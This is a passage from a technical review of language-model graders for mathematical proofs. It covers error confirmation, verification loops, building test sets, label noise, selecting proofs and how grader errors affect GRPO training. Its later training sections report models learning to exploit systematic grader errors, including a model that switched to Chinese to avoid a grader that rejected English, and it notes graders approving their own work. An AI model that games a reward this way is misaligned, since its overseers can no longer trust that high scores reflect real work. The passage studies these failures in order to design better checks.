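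The expert's score penalises missed errors, and the second model's rating penalises invented ones. Shao and colleagues then trained one model to do both jobs.

On held-out proofs, the average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. These ratings came from the same meta-verifier that the grader was trained to get high ratings from, so part of the gain may come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Expert ratings would be stronger evidence. Shao and colleagues also don't report how many correct proofs the grader rejects with and without confirmation.

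Kong and colleagues' later experiment is a more independent test, because it compares the final verdicts with expert labels. When they rewarded their grader only for its verdict, it caught 67.3% of flawed proofs and accepted 65.5% of correct ones. When they also rewarded the quality of its reasons, the figures were 72.1% and 66.1%. The test had only 94 proofs, so the improvement in catching flawed proofs amounts to fewer than five of them. Their second model's task was also easier than that of DeepSeek's, because it could compare each analysis with an expert's.

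#### Turning analyses into a label

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues first showed experts several analyses of each proof, so that the experts could review reported problems instead of searching from scratch. They then automated the review:

1. The grader writes $n$ independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that gives 0 or 0.5, the model makes $m$ assessments of the reported problems. The analysis is valid if a majority of the assessments confirm them.
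3. If at least $k$ of the analyses that give the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a genuine problem, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the proof goes to a human expert or out of the training set.

The paper gives no values for $n$, $m$ or $k$. With $n=8$ and $k=2$, for example, the rule works like this:

| Analyses that report a problem | Valid ones | Label |
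|---|---|---|
| Three give 0 | All three | 0 |
| Two give 0.5 | Neither | 1 |
| One gives 0 | That one | None |
| One gives 0 and three give 0.5 | Only the three | None |

The last row follows from reading the rule literally. The lowest score is 0, and no valid analysis supports that score, so one mistaken 0 keeps the proof from being labeled 0.5.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure. Leaving some proofs unlabelled probably helps accuracy, but it also removes some of the borderline proofs from which a grader might learn most. A grader that has to mark every proof doesn't have this option.

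#### Writing proofs

Shao and colleagues also trained the model to write proofs and assess them honestly. If the grader gives a proof the score $s$, and the model's own assessment gives it $s'$, the reward for a correctly formatted answer is

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}.$$

A model that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it accurately explains what is wrong with the proof, and nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

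For hard problems, the model starts with 64 proofs and grades each one 64 times. It then revises the best proofs using the reported problems, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passes all 64 gradings. In November 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that experts had marked the resulting proofs as follows:

- 5 of 6 problems solved at the 2025 IMO
- 4 of 6 solved, with partial credit on another, at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad
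- 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90

This search has no confirmation stage, so confirmation contributed only through training. If its mistakes were independent, a grader that wrongly objected 5% of the time would pass a correct proof 64 times in a row only about 4% of the time. The fully solved problems all had a proof that passed every grading, which suggests that false objections to those proofs were rare. But there is no comparison grader trained without the second model, so it is unknown how much confirmation helped.

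#### Later systems

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) runs the same kind of search with a much smaller model, starting from 128 proofs with 64 gradings each.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, from September 2026, uses more of the method. The training data for one of its models includes 52,016 examples of assessing an evaluation. The reward for another model is much like DeepSeek's but omits the part for self-assessment. The system scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one more than a gold medal required.

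Its search also requires unanimous full marks instead of confirming reported errors. Two models each grade every proof eight times, and a proof is accepted only if all 16 gradings give full marks. On 300 mostly difficult proofs labelled by a jury of three other models, this rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 full marks lowered false rejections to 59.4% but raised false acceptances to 17.0%.

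The paper defends the strict rule by arguing that a false acceptance ends the search, while a false rejection only delays it because the proof stays in the pool for revision. That argument doesn't apply to grading a fixed set of proofs, where a false rejection is a wrong result. Confirming the objections might recover more correct proofs than lowering the threshold does, but the paper doesn't test this.

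### Weaker forms of rechecking

Asking a model to reconsider its whole grade seems to help much less. In 2025, Ma and colleagues had a model grade a proof, criticise its own assessment and then give a final verdict.

| | First grade | After reflection | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, mean absolute error | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| o3, rank agreement | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini, mean absolute error | 1.40 | 1.43 | 1.42 |
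| o4-mini, rank agreement | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The changes in error are too small to mean much, and o3 did better with an ordinary single call (0.96). One likely reason is that the model sees its first assessment but is given no specific claim to test.

Their other staged design, which finds errors before scoring, helped o4-mini and hurt o3, perhaps because the two models started with different biases. With two stages, o4-mini's average overscoring fell from 0.76 points to 0.32. o3 had almost no bias to correct, and its rank agreement fell from 0.50 to 0.44. A list of errors probably pushes the second call towards lower scores, and neither stage specifically checks whether the listed errors are real.

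When Mahdavi and colleagues had a model pick the best of several judgements, GPT-OSS-120B gained precision but accepted fewer correct proofs. Qwen3-30B's precision also rose, from about 23% to 31%, while the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from almost 100% to 94%.

Like confirmation, picking the best judgement relies on the content of an objection instead of a vote count. Confirmation makes a strict rule more lenient, but here picking the best judgement made the grader stricter, because both models had been lenient and a well-argued objection from a minority of the judgements could now decide the verdict. The method brought no improvement when Mahdavi and colleagues used it to select among proofs. They suggest that it is useful mainly when a grader must give an absolute verdict and can't choose a threshold.

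### The solve-check-correct loop

In a system that revises its proofs, a mistaken objection can also send the writer off to fix something that was right. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, included an optional review to prevent this. Their loop, the source of the strict GIMO prompt, uses one model in every role:

1. The model writes a solution.
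2. It reviews and improves the solution. This gives it a second reasoning budget, since Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always used up its first.
3. As grader, it reports critical errors and justification gaps.
4. Optionally, it reviews each item in the report and deletes the mistaken ones.
5. It revises the solution using the report and returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and gives up if serious problems persist.

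Step 5 adds a further safeguard. If the model disagrees with an objection, its instructions encourage it to rewrite the passage more clearly so that the misunderstanding is less likely to recur.

Huang and Yang report that their loop solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with any one of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. The models scored between 21% and 38% when each picked the best of 32 attempts instead. In MathArena's independent test on a 2025 university competition, the loop raised Gemini's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

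Huang and Yang observed that the grader rarely missed critical errors but sometimes reported gaps that no mathematician would mind. They did not measure how often either happened, or compare the loop with and without the review in step 4.

### When both models share a misunderstanding

Later tests of the loop were less encouraging. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recounts an evaluation by Luong and colleagues on 30 hard olympiad-style problems. On 28 of them, the loop produced a solution that passed its own grader five times, but most of these solutions were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues use the term "cognitive well" for cases where revision leads to a flawed proof that both the solver and the grader accept as essentially correct.

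In their single run of the loop, Dang and colleagues found one such proof. It included an admission that it was incomplete and lacked the final step, yet the grader accepted it in 6 of 20 new checks. When they deleted the admission, the grader never accepted the proof. They concluded that the admission led the grader to check only whether the partial results were true, not whether they solved the problem. Candidate C could pass in a similar way, because what it proves about the easy case is true.

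A shared misunderstanding can defeat confirmation in three ways:

- No check objects, so there is nothing to confirm. In the audit from *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, one accepted proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and the jury gave it 0. All 24 gradings by the three Nemotron models had given it full marks.
- A check finds the error, but the confirming call dismisses it. If the confirming model believes the same false theorem as the proof's author, it will call the objection mistaken.
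- The confirming call upholds a false objection. If it upheld 80% of mistaken objections instead of 20%, five checks in the earlier example would reject 18% of correct proofs instead of 5%.

None of these papers measures how often a confirming model dismisses a true objection, which a developer would need to know to decide whether confirmation is safe.

A different model may help, though different models often share errors too. Another remedy is to test the disputed claim separately from the proof. Dang and colleagues extract a claim that the proof depends on, state it as a separate problem, and have new model calls try to prove both the claim and its negation. For candidate B, the claim would be that any $n$ different numbers from 1 to $2n$, none equal to $n+1$, include one that divides another. The numbers 2, 3 and 5 refute it for $n=3$, and a model can find them without seeing B's argument.

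With Gemini 2.5 Pro, removing this stage lowered the system's score on the 30 problems from 55% to 34.3%, even with a large computing budget. The stage also supplies proved lemmas to the solver, so better checking may explain only part of the difference.

A more direct test gave weaker evidence. Gemini 3 Flash settled 30 of 73 extracted claims when it saw them alone, and 25 when it also saw the original problem and earlier attempts. Dang and colleagues emphasise that the model did not settle 20 of those 30 claims when it had the extra context. But the totals imply that, with the context, it settled 15 of the 43 claims it had not settled alone. Its success rate with context was therefore about the same for the claims it settled alone (33%) as for the others (35%), so most of the 20 failures probably reflect random variation between attempts.

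## Testing a grader before relying on it

A grader's error rates depend on the model, the prompt and the proofs, so published figures give only a rough idea of how well it will do in a new setting. Anyone who plans to rely on a grader should first measure both error rates on proofs like the ones it will mark.

### Building a test set

1. Choose problems that match the intended use in subject and difficulty.
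2. Collect proofs from several models, including the one whose work the grader will mark.
3. For each problem, include both correct and flawed proofs, if possible by the same model. Some of the correct ones should take a different route from the official solution.
4. Have two experts mark each proof independently, without knowing who wrote it or what the grader decided. A third expert settles disagreements.
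5. Run the grader with its final prompt and settings. Report acceptance of correct proofs and error recall separately, with the number of proofs behind each.

The second step matters because a model may have particular trouble spotting its own mistakes. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 92% of o3's proofs correctly but only 79% of its own. o3 graded 77% of its own proofs correctly and 85% to 88% of those by the other three models. Qwen3-235B was the exception and graded its own proofs most accurately. Each figure is probably based on a few dozen proofs, so the exact gaps are unreliable.

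Expert marking takes some preparation. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges who had competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of selection for it. Four judges first marked about 300 proofs, roughly a third of them twice, to find ambiguities in the instructions. Judges could decline to mark a proof or flag a verdict as uncertain. They also saw a list of possible issues written by o4-mini, which could have pulled their verdicts towards that model's, but Dekoninck and colleagues found that the judges agreed with o4-mini about as often before they had the lists as after.

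The number of proofs needed to test a grader depends on the claim being tested. For a grader that catches about 90% of flawed proofs, measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 flawed proofs. Showing with 95% confidence that a grader accepts fewer than 1% of flawed proofs takes about 300 of them, with none accepted. Measuring how often it rejects correct proofs takes a similar number of correct ones. A developer also learns less from twenty proofs of one problem than from one proof of each of twenty problems, because a grader that misunderstands a problem may misjudge every proof of it.

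A grader may have seen the solutions to old problems in training. To estimate the effect, Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight graders the official solutions. Accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, so having seen a solution seems to matter little for yes-or-no verdicts. Having seen the human verdicts could matter more. The Open Proof Corpus is public, so newer models may have trained on its proofs together with the human verdicts on them.

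### How accurate the human labels are

Some proofs in the Open Proof Corpus were marked by two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. A vote over eight gradings by GPT-OSS-120B matched the human labels on 87.7% of the 292 test proofs. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers* (2025), Mahdavi and colleagues treat 90.4% as the accuracy of a human judge and conclude that the labels are too noisy to test strong graders.

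However, 90.4% is the rate at which two judges agree, and each judge is more accurate than that. If each one is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-p)^2+p^2=0.904.$$

This gives $p \approx 5\%$, as Dekoninck and colleagues calculate, so a perfect grader would match about 95% of the labels. A grader with true accuracy $g$ would match a share

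$$0.95\,g+0.05\,(1-g).$$

By this formula, GPT-OSS-120B's true accuracy is about 92%. GPT-5 matched 90.8% of the labels with a majority vote over five gradings, which implies a true accuracy of about 95%, the same as a single judge.

A grader could therefore outperform GPT-OSS-120B by more than the raw figures suggest, but the test set is too small to measure such improvements reliably. The scores of GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B differ by only nine proofs, and each score is uncertain by more than 3 points either way.

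The 5% estimate is also probably too low. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error. When an error is subtle enough for both judges to miss, they agree on the wrong verdict, and the calculation counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

### Flawed proofs labelled correct

Huang and colleagues found signs that human markers had missed errors in IMO-GradingBench. They read some of the proofs that human markers had given full marks but their progressive verification had rejected. They sorted the grader's objections into critical ones (an error or hard-to-fill gap that undermines the proof), minor ones (a slip that is easy to fix) and unfounded ones (a misunderstanding by the grader).

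| Grader | Proofs reviewed | Unfounded | Minor | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

For the stronger models, many apparent false rejections were therefore correct. GPT-5-mini accepted 85% of the proofs labelled correct, so its measured false rejection rate was 15%. If the 20 reviewed proofs are typical, then for every 100 proofs labelled correct, 7.5 of the 15 rejected had a critical flaw, 4.5 had a minor one and 3 had none. Removing the critically flawed proofs leaves 7.5 false rejections among 92.5 correct proofs, or about 8%. If minor flaws also justify rejection, the rate drops to about 3%. The same correction would barely change Qwen3-30B's rate, because nearly all its objections were unfounded.

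Wrong labels of this kind can also make a worse grader score higher than a better one. If 7.5% of the proofs labelled correct are really flawed, a perfect grader accepts only 92.5% of them, while a grader that passes everything accepts 100%.

One example from Huang and colleagues shows how markers can miss such a flaw. The problem asks for all functions on the whole numbers that satisfy a certain equation. In two cases, the proof looks for a function that is zero exactly at the multiples of 2, or of 3, and finds one. It never shows that the zeros must follow that pattern, so it has not ruled out other solutions. A marker who only compares the final list of functions with the official answer would see nothing wrong.

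Another printed example is less convincing. GPT-5 flagged a sign error in a geometry proof that had received 7 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that the proof deserved 5 or 6, although the error cancels out later. But the proof printed with GPT-5's comment uses different coordinates and doesn't contain the disputed coefficient, so the comment and the proof seem to be mismatched.

The review was also limited because Huang and colleagues judged objections raised by their own method and looked only at proofs that the grader had rejected and the labels had passed. Any correction to those labels improves the grader's results. A fairer audit would have independent experts re-mark the proofs on which the grader and the labels disagree in either direction, along with a random sample of those on which they agree. It would then rescore every grader against the corrected labels.

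To address the label problem, Huang and colleagues built another test set, QiuZhen-Bench, from 1,054 problems in university contests and doctoral qualifying exams. GPT-5 supplies the labels, and they use the set to test weaker models. Labels from GPT-5 are cheap, but the test then measures agreement with GPT-5, so a grader that overlooks the same errors would look better than it is.

### Scoring well without reading the mathematics

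A grader can also do well on a test set by relying on clues unrelated to whether a proof is valid. The two simple methods described earlier, a small classifier and a rule based on the word "triangle" and a line of dashes, matched 75% and 65% of the labels in the Open Proof Corpus test set, respectively. Mahdavi and colleagues note that the classifier beat Claude Sonnet 4 (71%) and the rule beat GPT-4.1 (61%).

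Only 36% of the test proofs are correct, so a grader that rejected everything would score about 64%, just a few proofs short of the rule. The rule's lead over GPT-4.1 therefore mostly shows how poor GPT-4.1 was at this task. The classifier is stronger evidence of usable clues, because it beat the reject-everything grader by 11 points.

A grader can predict labels without checking the reasoning if the test set is unbalanced. For some kinds of problem, such as geometry, most of the proofs are flawed, so the problem statement alone helps predict the label. Some models also write more correct proofs than others, so anything that identifies the model helps too. Carefully checked labels don't remove this problem. Mahdavi and colleagues consider their own set of 204 competition proofs the most reliably labelled of those they use, but most of its correct proofs come from Gemini, so a grader that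 merely favoured Gemini's style would do well on it.

Including correct and flawed proofs of the same problem prevents the grader from using the problem as a clue, and taking both from the same model makes style a weaker clue. Candidates A and B from the running example are an ideal pair because they share a problem, a style and nearly all their text. A grader can tell them apart only by noticing that B applies the induction hypothesis to too few numbers.

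As a further check, Mahdavi and colleagues built the test described earlier, which has equal numbers of right and wrong final answers to each of 19 problems. They chose problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved at least once but less than 70% of the time, and had GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B write the solutions. A program checks the final answers, so no human has to label them. A grader that relies only on the problem type or on which model wrote the solution should have a precision of about 50%, so a clearly higher precision suggests that it is assessing the content.

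The grader must not see the expected answer during this test. When Mahdavi and colleagues supplied it, Qwen3-30B's precision rose from 60% to 92%, because the task had largely become comparing two numbers. Precision should also be considered alongside the share of solutions accepted. With the strict GIMO prompt, GPT-OSS-120B reached about 95% precision but accepted only 2% of the solutions with right answers.

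The test can expose a grader that relies on style, but it can't replace expert labels. A solution with the right answer may still have an invalid argument, so a grader that rejects it isn't necessarily wrong. Many proof problems, including the running example, also have no final answer to check.

### Planting errors

A developer can plant errors in correct proofs to get test cases with known faults. Ospanov and colleagues built Trojan-Bench this way. They picked a target score at random and inserted errors that should lower the proof's score to that target under the marking scheme. Errors in the basic parts of a proof lose more points, because later steps often depend on those parts.

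Two experts then marked the 48 resulting solutions independently. They gave the same score to 58% of them and came within one point of each other on 85%. We therefore can't expect exact agreement from a grader on this scale, even when the errors were planted.

This method makes it easy to test whether a grader rejects a proof for the right reason, since the grader's report should name the planted error. It also produces pairs of proofs that differ in one step, such as candidates A and B. A developer can make many such pairs by changing an inequality, dropping a condition or removing a case. If the grader accepts both versions, it has missed the planted error.

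Ospanov and colleagues also automated the process. Claude Opus 4.6 inserts the errors, then criticises and revises the result until it passes the criticism step twice in a row, with at most five rounds. Experts marked a sample of 50 solutions and came within one point of the intended score on 83% of them. On the same problems, the graders' average kappa was 0.07 higher for the automated solutions than for the human-made ones, so the automated set seems somewhat easier to grade. They left Claude Opus 4.6 out of the models they tested because models tend to approve their own work.

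Planted errors are a useful addition to tests on a model's own mistakes, but they can't adequately replace them. A person who edits a good solution usually leaves most of it sound, while a model that can't solve a problem may build a whole proof on a false idea. Tests with planted errors can therefore show how well a grader notices a local fault, but not how often it will accept the flawed proofs it is given in practice. They also don't show how it grades correct proofs that take a different approach from the reference solution. Nor can they be used on unsolved problems, because they require a reference solution and a marking scheme.

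### University-level proofs

A grader that passes a test on olympiad proofs may still do badly in other areas. *QEDBENCH* covers 272 problems in ten subjects from upper undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five models wrote the proofs and seven graded them, with Gemini 3.0 Pro in both groups. 48 experts also spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs. Where possible, two experts marked the proofs of each problem, with a third to settle disagreements, and they were instructed to give full credit to valid alternative proofs.

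Several graders gave scores that were much too high. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 inflated average scores by up to 0.18, DeepSeek-V3 by up to 0.20, Qwen 2.5 Max by up to 0.30 and Llama 4 Maverick by up to 0.36. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. It must therefore have passed at least about 70% of the proofs that the experts failed (22.5 of the 32.3 in every 100).

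Newer models can be lenient too. In the July 2026 test by Kong and colleagues described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 missed more than 60% of the flawed university-level proofs.

The share of correct proofs also varied between subjects. According to the experts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote acceptable proofs for every differential equations problem but only 27.3% of combinatorics problems. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct proofs and rejects 80% of flawed ones in both subjects. Of the proofs it accepted from this set, 100% would be correct in differential equations and 63% in combinatorics. Results should be reported by subject, because an average over both would hide how often the grader's approvals are wrong in combinatorics.

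### Tests with only one kind of proof

The most informative test of a lenient grader may be a set of convincing proofs that are all wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues came across such a set by accident when they tried to use GPT-5 to reduce their own marking. GPT-OSS-120B had written 24 proofs for each of Problems 5 and 6 of USAMO 2025, using various methods that use extra computation to find a good proof. All 48 proofs were flawed, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them.

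That is an accuracy of 85%, not far below the 90% or more that leading models reached on ProofBench, but every proof GPT-5 accepted was wrong. If one in 50 such proofs were correct and GPT-5 always accepted the correct ones, only about one in eight accepted proofs would be correct. GPT-5 was also much stronger than the model that wrote the proofs, so using a better model as the grader did not solve the problem.

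With 48 proofs, the actual rate of false acceptance could be between about 7% and 27%, and the uncertainty is larger still because the proofs covered only two problems. The set contained no correct proofs, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-5 would have rejected one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a more recent result with the opposite gap. In July 2026, Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each of the six problems of that year's IMO, without tools. A model drafted a marking scheme for each problem, and Anthropic checked the schemes against public solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview graded the solutions independently, and a solution counted as correct only if all three accepted it.

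The panel accepted all 24 solutions. Human experts marked one solution to each of the six problems, chosen in advance, and gave them all full marks. These results are good evidence that Claude Opus 5 solved the problems, and they show that three graders who must agree don't always reject correct proofs. But they don't measure error recall, because the sample contains no proof known to be flawed, and a panel that accepted every proof would have produced the same result.

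The six human marks also leave some doubt about the other 18 solutions. If 39% of the solutions that the panel accepted were flawed, six chosen at random would still all be correct about 5% of the time. The model that wrote the proofs is strong enough that such a high error rate seems unlikely. But the panel's approval adds less assurance than approval from three independent graders would, because two of its three graders come from the same developer as the model and may share some of its misunderstandings.

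Anthropic could easily have made this a test of the panel as well by including some flawed solutions to the same six problems, written by weaker models. The panel could have graded them with the same marking schemes, mixed in with the solutions from Claude Opus 5. With human marks on the added solutions, Anthropic could have reported how many flawed proofs the panel caught and how many correct ones it accepted.

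## Using grades to select proofs and to train models

When a model writes several proofs of a problem, a grader can choose which one to keep. In training, the grades also determine what kinds of proof the model learns to write. Both uses depend on how well the grader ranks proofs of the same problem, so a grader that is uniformly too strict can still do well. But in both uses, the more proofs it grades, the more likely it is to give one of them a high grade it doesn't deserve.

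### Picking the best of several proofs

In best-of-n selection, a model writes $n$ proofs and the system keeps the one with the highest grade. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and human experts marked all 464. Graders built on o3 then chose one proof per problem, and the researchers judged each grader by the average human score of the proofs it chose.

The proofs chosen by a yes-or-no grader averaged 2.48 points out of 7. ProofGrader, the finished grader, takes the median of five gradings made with a reference solution and a marking scheme. The proofs it chose averaged 4.14. Choosing by the human scores gave 4.62, the highest average possible with these proofs.

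A yes-or-no grader can't distinguish a proof worth 5 from one worth 7 if it accepts both, and it gives no basis for choosing if it rejects all 16. But the finer scale doesn't explain all of ProofGrader's lead, because a grader that gave scores from 0 to 7 without a reference or a scheme also chose much worse proofs than the graders with a scheme.

ProofGrader also beat two methods in which o3 compared proofs in pairs. For 16 proofs, a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons, comparing every pair takes 120, and ProofGrader takes 80 gradings.

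Mahdavi and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Scaling Generative Verifiers*. They used the same 29 problems and 60 others from the Open Proof Corpus, each with eight proofs by o4-mini. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B graded every proof 32 times. Scores from 0 to 7 were not consistently better than yes-or-no verdicts at finding a correct proof. Adding a reference solution or a marking scheme did not help either, and it made Qwen3-235B's choices worse.

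Two differences probably explain much of the conflict. An average of 32 yes-or-no verdicts can take 33 values, so it can rank proofs more finely than a single verdict can. The two papers also emphasise different measures. Only 14 of the 29 problems have a proof worth 6 or 7 points. The other 15 have no correct proof, but a good choice among their flawed ones still raises the average score. The 14 solved problems can contribute at most 98 of the 134 points behind the experts' average of 4.62, so at least a quarter of that average comes from the other 15. When Mahdavi and colleagues measured the average score instead, the 0-to-7 scale did better. That scale therefore seems most useful for finding the best unfinished proof, for example to revise it.

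The samples are too small to settle finer questions. One problem changes the success rate by 3.4 percentage points on the smaller set and 1.7 on the larger one. If a grader finds a correct proof for 40% of 29 problems, the uncertainty from the choice of problems is about 18 points either way. Mahdavi and colleagues repeated each test eight times, which averages out the grader's randomness but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Ma and colleagues' gap between 2.48 and 4.14 is much larger than one or two problems could produce. It totals 48 points, as much as raising nearly seven problems from 0 to 7.

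### Larger pools of proofs

Writing more proofs gives the grader more chances to find a correct one, but also more chances to accept a flawed one. Suppose every proof written for a problem is flawed and the grader accepts each independently with probability 5%. It will accept at least one of 16 proofs 56% of the time, and at least one of 256 almost always. Ma and colleagues found that some selection methods got worse as the number of proofs grew, though ProofGrader did not.

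Grading a large pool of proofs also takes many model calls. Mahdavi and colleagues generated 256 proofs, cut them to 16 with a knockout tournament and graded the survivors 32 times each. This takes about 750 calls, whereas grading all 256 proofs 32 times each would take more than 8,000. In a preliminary test on one problem, USAMO 2025 Problem 2, the method chose a correct proof half of the time, while a baseline without the extra computation never did.

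Adding proofs from a second model can raise the score more than adding proofs from the first. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, three other models judged the top-ranked proofs of 30 problems, with a maximum of 210 points. The chosen proofs earned 135 points when one Nemotron model made 128 attempts per problem. Adding another 128 attempts from the same model raised the score to 139. Adding 64 attempts from a differently trained version instead raised it to 159, at about the same total cost.

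The Nemotron system also shows why selection needs scores as well as a pass mark. Its search stops when every grading gives a proof full marks, but that rule can't rank proofs that fail. In one test, a single-model search accepted proofs for 23 problems, and these proofs earned 152 points. Submitting the highest-ranked proof for each of the other seven problems added 28 points. When the full system has several finalists, it averages 48 scores for each and submits the one with the highest average.

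Even so, a high average can come from errors that models share. At the 2026 IMO, the system's own graders and the three outside models both gave its work about 32 points, but the official score was 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each.

### How training uses the grades

Many training runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which each output competes with others written for the same problem. The model writes a group of proofs, and the grader gives proof $i$ a reward $r_i$. Its advantage is

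$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes proofs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *PaperGym* (2026) uses the same calculation to train models on research plans graded with rubrics.

If a grader takes the same number of points off every proof, $r_i$ and $\bar r$ fall by the same amount and the advantages don't change. But if it ranks the proofs in the wrong order, it rewards the wrong proof.

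A stricter grader rarely lowers every grade by the same amount. It can't take a point off a proof that already has 0, and a yes-or-no grader that becomes stricter changes its verdict on some proofs and not on others.

### A group of eight proofs

Suppose a model writes eight proofs of the running example, and four checks each accept or reject every proof. The first proof uses odd parts, like the reference solution. The second is candidate A, the valid induction proof. Candidates B and C are flawed but convincing, and the other four proofs have cruder errors. Under the mean rule, the reward is the share of checks that accept the proof. Under pessimistic aggregation, the reward is 1 if all four checks accept and 0 otherwise.

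| Proof | Checks that accept it | Mean reward | Advantage | Pessimistic reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd parts (correct) | 4 | 1 | +1.26 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Candidate A (correct) | 4 | 1 | +1.26 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Candidate B | 3 | 0.75 | +0.63 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Candidate C | 3 | 0.75 | +0.63 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Two cruder proofs | 1 each | 0.25 | −0.63 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Two cruder proofs | 0 each | 0 | −1.26 | 0 | −0.58 |

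Under the mean rule, B and C score above the group's average, so training makes the model more likely to write proofs like them. Pessimistic aggregation removes that reward, so training reinforces only the two correct proofs.

The next table shows the advantages after three kinds of mistake.

| Mistake | Rule | Odd parts | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check rejects A | Mean | +1.46 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
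| One check rejects A | Pessimistic | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| One check rejects each correct proof | Mean | +0.96 | +0.96 | +0.96 |
| One check rejects each correct proof | Pessimistic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four checks accept B | Mean | +1.11 | +1.11 | +1.11 |
| All four checks accept B | Pessimistic | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 |

A single mistaken objection to A matters much more under pessimistic aggregation. Training then discourages A as much as the worthless proofs and strongly reinforces the odd-parts proof. If the grader often objects to unfamiliar approaches, the model will gradually learn to avoid them.

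If each correct proof receives one objection, all eight pessimistic rewards are 0. No reward differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the group. The mean rule still rewards better proofs more than cruder ones, but it rewards A and B equally.

Pessimism doesn't help if every check misses B's error. It also doesn't help when all eight proofs for a problem are flawed and one of them still passes. That proof would be the only one rewarded, with an advantage of +2.65.

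A strict rule can remove the signal from many groups. If it rejects every flawed proof and independently rejects each correct one with probability $\phi$, a group with $k$ correct proofs has no signal with probability $\phi^k$. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* used a unanimous 16-check rule to stop a search, and the rule rejected 81.3% of the correct proofs in a difficult test set. If the same rule were used as a reward, 66% of groups with two correct proofs would have no signal. The real share could be higher, since *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites evidence that groups with yes-or-no rewards lose their signal more often than they would if outcomes were independent.

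The Nemotron team used dynamic sampling, which keeps groups without a signal from shrinking the training batch. The team also trained only on problems that the model had solved in one to three of four attempts. These measures save computation, but they don't let the model learn from a correct proof that the grader rejected.

### Which mistakes do more harm

There appear to be no 2026 training runs on proofs that differ only in the grader's design or only in the rule for combining its verdicts. The closest comparisons come from other tasks.

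*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) retrained a small model on problems with checkable answers and corrupted some of the rewards. With correct rewards, GRPO reached an average accuracy of 48.4%. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 47.8% when 10% of right answers went unrewarded and to 46.8% when 10% of wrong answers were rewarded, so false acceptances did more damage than false rejections.

Those errors were random, so the model couldn't learn to cause them. Graders also make systematic errors, which a model can learn to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce its errors. It also finds that a grader's accuracy on a fixed test set only roughly predicts how well training with that grader will go.

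*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested systematic grading errors by training 4-billion-parameter models against several degraded graders. The models had to explain decisions made under rules written as code, a task that a program could check exactly. Errors that preserved the ranking of the explanations were harmless, which fits the GRPO formula. Among errors that changed the ranking, the damage grew 2.3 times as steeply when the grader was too generous as when it was too harsh.

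Harsh errors can still shape what a model learns. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a grader rejected every answer written in English, so a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy improved after a delay. If a grader rejects everything from one domain, the model can't make progress in that domain. A proof grader that fails every alternative proof could similarly teach the model to prefer the official route on some problems, and give it no useful signal on problems where it can find only another route.

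The evidence that false acceptances are worse than false rejections is not conclusive. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on programming tasks and found that a grader could accept nearly all correct programs and still give poor rewards. But it used only one run per grader and warns that the comparison doesn't show false acceptances to be worse in themselves.

*ARES* (2026) compared grader designs more directly, using the same general training data and GRPO settings for each. Question-specific rubrics gave the best average result over seven benchmarks, and a general rubric did better than a holistic grader. Comparing answers with a reference gave the best score on a medical benchmark but was unstable elsewhere. This ranking resembles the results for proof graders, though the questions were open-ended and did not ask for proofs.

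### QED-Nano: choosing the grader

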